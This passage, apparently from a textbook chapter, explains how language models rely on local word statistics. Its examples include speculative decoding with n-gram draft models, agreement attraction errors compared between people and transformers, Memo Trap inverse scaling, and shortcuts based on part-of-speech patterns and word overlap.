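Local statistics can also make a large model faster. A language model normally runs its whole network once for each token it generates. In speculative decoding, a faster draft model proposes the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. If the draft model gave a token probability q and the large model gives it p, the large model accepts the token with probability p/q, or always if p is at least q. After a rejection, it discards the rest of the draft and draws a replacement token from a corrected distribution. This procedure leaves the large model's output probabilities unchanged,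 so poor drafts affect only its speed.

The average acceptance rate, α, is

α = 1 − ½ × Σ over tokens t of |p(t) − q(t)|

In speculative decoding, the share of an n-gram model's proposed tokens that a network is expected to accept is 1 minus the variational distance between their predictions. Nguyen used the same distance to compare a network with n-gram rules. Nguyen's back-off model was 0.47 away from the network on average, so the network would accept about 53% of that model's proposals on similar children's stories.

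Paudel, Ginn and colleagues (2026), in *Speculative Decoding and the Curse of Multilinguality*, tested n-gram models as draft models for Qwen and Llama models in 13 languages, nine of which have little text online. The large models translated from English into each language and wrote short stories in it. In every language, bigrams had the highest acceptance rate of the n-gram lengths tested. The limited training data may explain this result better than the large models' behavior does. The n-gram training text ranged from about 46,000 tokens in Occitan to 25 million in Hindi, and most longer sequences never recur in so little text.

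The large models accepted far fewer tokens from the bigram drafts than from small neural networks, but the bigram drafts cost almost nothing to run. The expected speed-up is

speed-up = (1 − α^(γ+1)) / [(1 − α) × (γc + 1)]

where γ is the number of tokens in each draft and c is the cost of a draft pass relative to a pass of the large model. Suppose γ is 2. A neural draft with an acceptance rate of 60% and half the large model's cost gives a speed-up of 0.98, which is a slight slowdown. A bigram draft with an acceptance rate of only 20% and no cost gives 1.24.

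Paudel and colleagues' results fit this reasoning. Their 1-billion-parameter Llama took too much compute to be a useful draft for the 3-billion-parameter one, and bigrams nearly always beat it, even after further training to match the larger model's outputs. With Qwen, the neural draft was much smaller than the main model, and bigrams tended to do worse than it on translation but often did better on stories.

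### Attraction errors in people and models

People make some of the same agreement errors as language models. Speakers sometimes say sentences like "The key to the cabinets were rusty", and readers slow down less at the ungrammatical "were" after "cabinets" than after "cabinet". Psychologists call this agreement attraction.

Earlier comparisons with transformers mostly tested this one construction, often with a single model. *Diverging Transformer Predictions for Human Sentence Processing* (von der Malsburg and Padó, 2026) tested 11 transformers with up to 4 billion parameters on two constructions. The human data came from experiments that Matthew Wagers and colleagues published in 2009, in which people read sentences one word at a time at their own pace. In both constructions, readers showed attraction only when the subject was singular and the verb wrongly plural.

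The first set had sentences such as "The slogan on the posters unsurprisingly was/were designed". All 11 models showed the human effect. On average, the surprisal of the ungrammatical "were" was 2.4 bits lower after "posters" than after "poster". The average surprisals also show how far each noun shifted the balance between the two verb forms:

| Sentence beginning | Average odds in favour of the right verb |
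|---|---|
| The slogan on the poster unsurprisingly | "was", about 150 to 1 |
| The slogan on the posters unsurprisingly | "was", about 30 to 1 |
| The slogans on the posters unsurprisingly | "were", about 50 to 1 |
| The slogans on the poster unsurprisingly | "were", about 40 to 1 |

The models strongly favour the right verb in every row, but changing "poster" to "posters" makes the odds about five times worse.

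Exact word sequences are an unlikely cause. "Posters unsurprisingly" is so rare that an n-gram model would usually back off to "unsurprisingly" alone, which is the same in every row. The models seem instead to respond to the noun being plural, either because it is the most recent noun or because they partly mistake it for the subject.

In the second set, the subject is next to the verb and the distracting noun comes earlier, as in "The marines who the officer want to promote". A 4-gram model predicts the verb from only "who the officer", so "marines" cannot affect its prediction, and the nearest-noun rule gives the right answer. People still showed attraction here, so not all human attraction comes from very short word sequences.

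No model reproduced the whole human pattern on these sentences. Most showed the human effect, but the three XGLM models did not. Ten of the 11 models also assigned lower surprisal to the grammatical verb "want" in "The marine who the officers want to promote" than to the same verb after "The marines who the officers". People showed no such effect, and theories of attraction predict the opposite, if anything.

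Models and people may make the same agreement errors for different reasons. Psychologists usually explain attraction errors in people by how memory works. The plural verb prompts a search for a plural subject, and "cabinets" is a partial match. Transformers can attend to the whole context and do not have the same memory limits. Von der Malsburg and Padó also raise the possibility that transformers learned the errors from human writing. A model could then imitate the most common human mistakes without having anything like human memory, and it might differ from people in constructions where such mistakes are rarer in print. Nobody has checked this against the models' training data.

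### Familiar phrases with unfamiliar endings

A clearer failure occurs when a prompt asks for something other than the usual next word. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, ran a public contest to find tasks on which larger language models do worse. One winning entry, Memo Trap, has 936 items such as this:

> Write a quote that ends in the word "heavy": Absence makes the heart grow

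The model passes if it gives "heavy" a higher probability than "fonder", the proverb's usual ending. Human judges agreed with the intended answers on every item in a sample. In most families of models, accuracy fell steadily as training compute increased. GPT-4 scored below the 50% expected from guessing, and below every GPT-3 model. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that larger models rely more on what they learned in training, and so less on the prompt. They also note that the test could wrongly fail a model that would write the familiar word first and then continue to a new ending.

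In *Emergent Inabilities?*, Michaelov and Bergen (2023) tested eight Pythia models, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight checkpoints each. Accuracy on Memo Trap fell as model size and the amount of training text increased, and it fell faster during training in the larger models.

This seems to conflict with the training histories, in which networks, especially large ones, move away from unigram and bigram predictions. But Memo Trap depends on sequences longer than bigrams. Many words can follow "grow", and "fonder" becomes nearly certain only after "Absence makes the heart grow", so predicting it by counting requires a 6-gram model. Larger models and longer training make such sequences easier to memorise, so a network can become less like a bigram model and more prone to reciting fixed phrases. In the example, even a 6-gram model could not use the instruction, because it conditions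 on only the previous five words and "heavy" is six words before the blank.

Later models can do better when they reason before answering, though not always. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini improved on Memo Trap as they reasoned longer. Claude Sonnet 4 did worse with extended reasoning than without it, then held steady as the reasoning grew longer.

Small models without such reasoning still fail often. In *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested four open instruction-tuned models. They kept only phrases that a model completed in the familiar way when not instructed otherwise. The last column shows the results after they changed the model's internal state. In the remaining cases, the output contained both endings or neither.

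| Model | Familiar ending | Instructed ending | Instructed ending after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.7% | 30.0% | 53.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 70.3% | 27.5% | 48.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 76.1% | 16.2% | 20.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | 83.8% | 5.3% | 13.4% |

These figures are not comparable with the 2023 accuracies, because Lou and colleagues selected phrases familiar to each model and let it generate text freely. The models are also small and date from 2024 and 2025, so the table is weak evidence about the largest models of late 2026.

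To change the internal state, Lou and colleagues used a direction they had found with factual questions. They gave a model each question alone and then with a passage that stated a false answer, and took the difference between its average internal vectors in the two cases:

v = average vector for the question alone − average vector for the question with the passage

Moving a model's state against v, towards the vectors for questions with a passage, made it use the prompt more. Llama and Mistral produced the instructed ending nearly twice as often. These two models must therefore have encoded more of the instruction than their usual answers showed, but the familiar phrase outweighed it. The gains for Gemma and Qwen were much smaller, so it is unclear whether the same is true of them.

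### Answering from the form of a question

Models can also rely on a sequence of parts of speech. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that correctly answers "France" to "Where is Paris located?" but gives the same answer to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", a meaningless question with the same sequence of parts of speech. The sequence resembles an n-gram over parts of speech, except that it covers the whole question and indicates what kind of answer to give.

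To study this in a controlled setting, they fine-tuned three sizes of the open model OLMo 2 on about 21,600 facts from Wikipedia. Each kind of fact had its own sentence pattern. For countries, one wording was "[Paris] is generally understood to have a fundamental association with [France]". They kept the sentences vague so that the meaning would not reveal whether the answer should be a country, an occupation or a musical genre.

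The table shows the percentage of correct completions. In each cell, the first number is for the pattern paired with that kind of fact in training, and the second is for a pattern paired with a different kind.

| Wording | 1B model | 7B model | 13B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 93 → 42 | 92 → 51 | 94 → 40 |
| Synonyms | 91 → 40 | 91 → 43 | 93 → 42 |
| Antonyms | 90 → 41 | 90 → 49 | 93 → 56 |
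| Random words of the same classes | 24 → 25 | 22 → 27 | 13 → 24 |
| Paraphrase with a different pattern | 53 → 44 | 75 → 63 | 84 → 50 |

The models were about as accurate with antonyms as with synonyms, so their predictions depended little on whether the sentence still expressed the original relation. Accuracy fell sharply when the sentence had the pattern of a different type of fact, so the models were not relying only on a memorised association between "Paris" and "France".

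But the pattern of word classes was not enough by itself, since accuracy was only 13% to 24% when random words of the same classes replaced the original ones. The Paris example is therefore more extreme than the typical result in this experiment. The training also encouraged the shortcut, because the sentences were so vague that their form was the best available clue to which fact the model should supply. The experiment shows that models readily learn such a link when the data contains it. Shaib and colleagues also report signs of it in models they had not fine-tuned, including GPT-4o.

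A shortcut can ignore syntax without relying on n-gram statistics. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019), McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen studied models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. BERT and other models of the time tended to answer yes whenever all the words of the second sentence appeared in the first. For example, they would accept that "The judge was paid by the lawyer" implies "The judge paid the lawyer". On sentences built so that this rule gives the wrong answer, the models mostly scored far below chance.

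Word overlap compares two sentences, works at any distance and can ignore word order, so it doesn't depend on which words usually come next to each other. The models had learned to rely on it from a training set in which a sentence usually did follow logically from another that shared its words. Adding counterexamples to that set largely corrected them. A related error in the same study is closer to the agreement cases. Models concluded from "The judge near the lawyers slept" that "The lawyers slept", which is an unbroken run of words in the first sentence but not a phrase in its structure.

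### When the frequent sequence outweighs the rest

In the harmful cases, as in the cabinet sentence, two sources of information favour different words, and the result depends on their relative strength. Suppose that in a small model the proverb favours "fonder" by 5 to 1 and the instruction favours "heavy" by 10 to 1. If the model multiplies the odds, "heavy" is twice as likely as "fonder". In a larger model, the proverb might favour "fonder" by 1,000 to 1 and the instruction "heavy" by 100 to 1. The larger model responds ten times as strongly to the instruction, but "fonder" is still ten times as likely as "heavy".

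Accuracy can thus fall with size even if larger models use instructions better, provided their memory for fixed phrases improves faster. It can rise again if training or reasoning strengthens the effect of the instruction enough. Similarly, a rare structure is a problem for agreement only if the evidence for the subject is weaker than the influence of nearby words. This is why nearby words influenced the models in the slogan experiment, but the models still favoured the right verb by 30 to 1.

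In most text, local statistics don't conflict with syntax, because subjects usually stand close to their verbs and people who quote a proverb nearly always finish it in the usual way. This is why Wick and colleagues' LSTM lost more correct answers than it gained when they penalized trigram predictions.
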